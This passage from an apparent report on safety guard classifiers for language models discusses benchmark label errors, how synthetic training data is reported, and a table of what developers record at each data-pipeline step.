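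Hu (2026), who had no guard model to promote, reports more reassuring results in *Safety-Flag*. Two language models from different companies relabeled a balanced set of 150 items from six benchmarks, seeing each benchmark's policy but not its labels. Their agreement with the benchmark labels, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.89 and 0.87, so each model disagreed with about 6% of the labels.

This is compatible with HaloGuard's finding. On a balanced test set, its smaller model would fail on about 7% of prompts. If half of those failures were label errors, about 3.5% of all labels would be wrong. A few wrong labels can therefore account for a large share of a good guard's failures, so small differences in score between the best guards mean little.

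A sounder correction would start with a random sample that includes examples the guard got right. Reviewers from outside the team would label the sample by the benchmark's policy without seeing the existing labels or the guard's answers. The developer would then apply the corrected labels to every guard in the comparison.

### What to record at each step

Readers can judge these tests only if the developer says how the data was made. Evertz and colleagues reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. Two researchers checked each paper for nine common problems. Ten papers trained models on text written by other models, which risks degrading the trained model, and none discussed this risk. Those ten are 13.9% of all the papers and 22% of the 45 that involved training.

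The reviewers recorded a risk but didn't measure any damage, so the ten models weren't necessarily faulty. In the team's own experiment, a small code model's output became steadily less predictable over ten generations, each trained on the output of the one before. A guard trained only once on generated text is at much lower risk. Shortcuts may be the more common problem. The reviewers found them present or likely in 22 papers, only two of which discussed them.

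Evertz and colleagues recommend reporting the share of synthetic data and how it differs from the real data. *Baszta* (2026), which describes a Polish safety classifier, does both. Of the classifier's 26,248 training records, 1,294 (4.9%) are synthetic. All of these are harmful requests phrased as commands, while most of the other data consists of statements. The classifier might therefore treat commands as a sign of harm, which a reader can test by giving it harmless commands.

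The next table lists what a developer should record, with entries for the running example.

| Step | What to record | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| Generation | Generator and version, full templates and lists, sampling settings, refusals, and texts received per cell | 12,000 records from 2,400 cells |
| Rule filters | Every rule in full, with deletions by class, topic and language | 1,200 harmful and 150 harmless records deleted |
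| Duplicate removal | Similarity measure, threshold, order of comparison, and whether records can delete others from the opposite class | 1,300 harmful and 850 harmless records deleted |
| Label checks | Judge and its prompt, rejected records, sampling method, and errors by class with intervals | 4 errors in 200 random records, or 0.8% to 5.0% |
| Balancing | Counts before and after by class, category and source, any weights, and the expected base rate | 1,500 harmless records discarded; 1% of traffic harmful |
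| Testing | How the data was split, results for each source, both error rates, thresholds and label corrections | Random split only, so no evidence about other sources |

Researchers should also report the exact model and settings behind each result. *HaloGuard 1.0* gives the larger model's false positive rate on English benchmarks as 4.7% in one table and 3.5% in another, and a reader can't tell which to use.

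Anyone repeating the tests needs details about each record, not just totals. HaloGuard's developers store each record's category, source, generation method, language and pair identifier. With fields like these, another developer can hold out one source or language at a time, keep pairs together and retrain the guard without rebuilding the pipeline.
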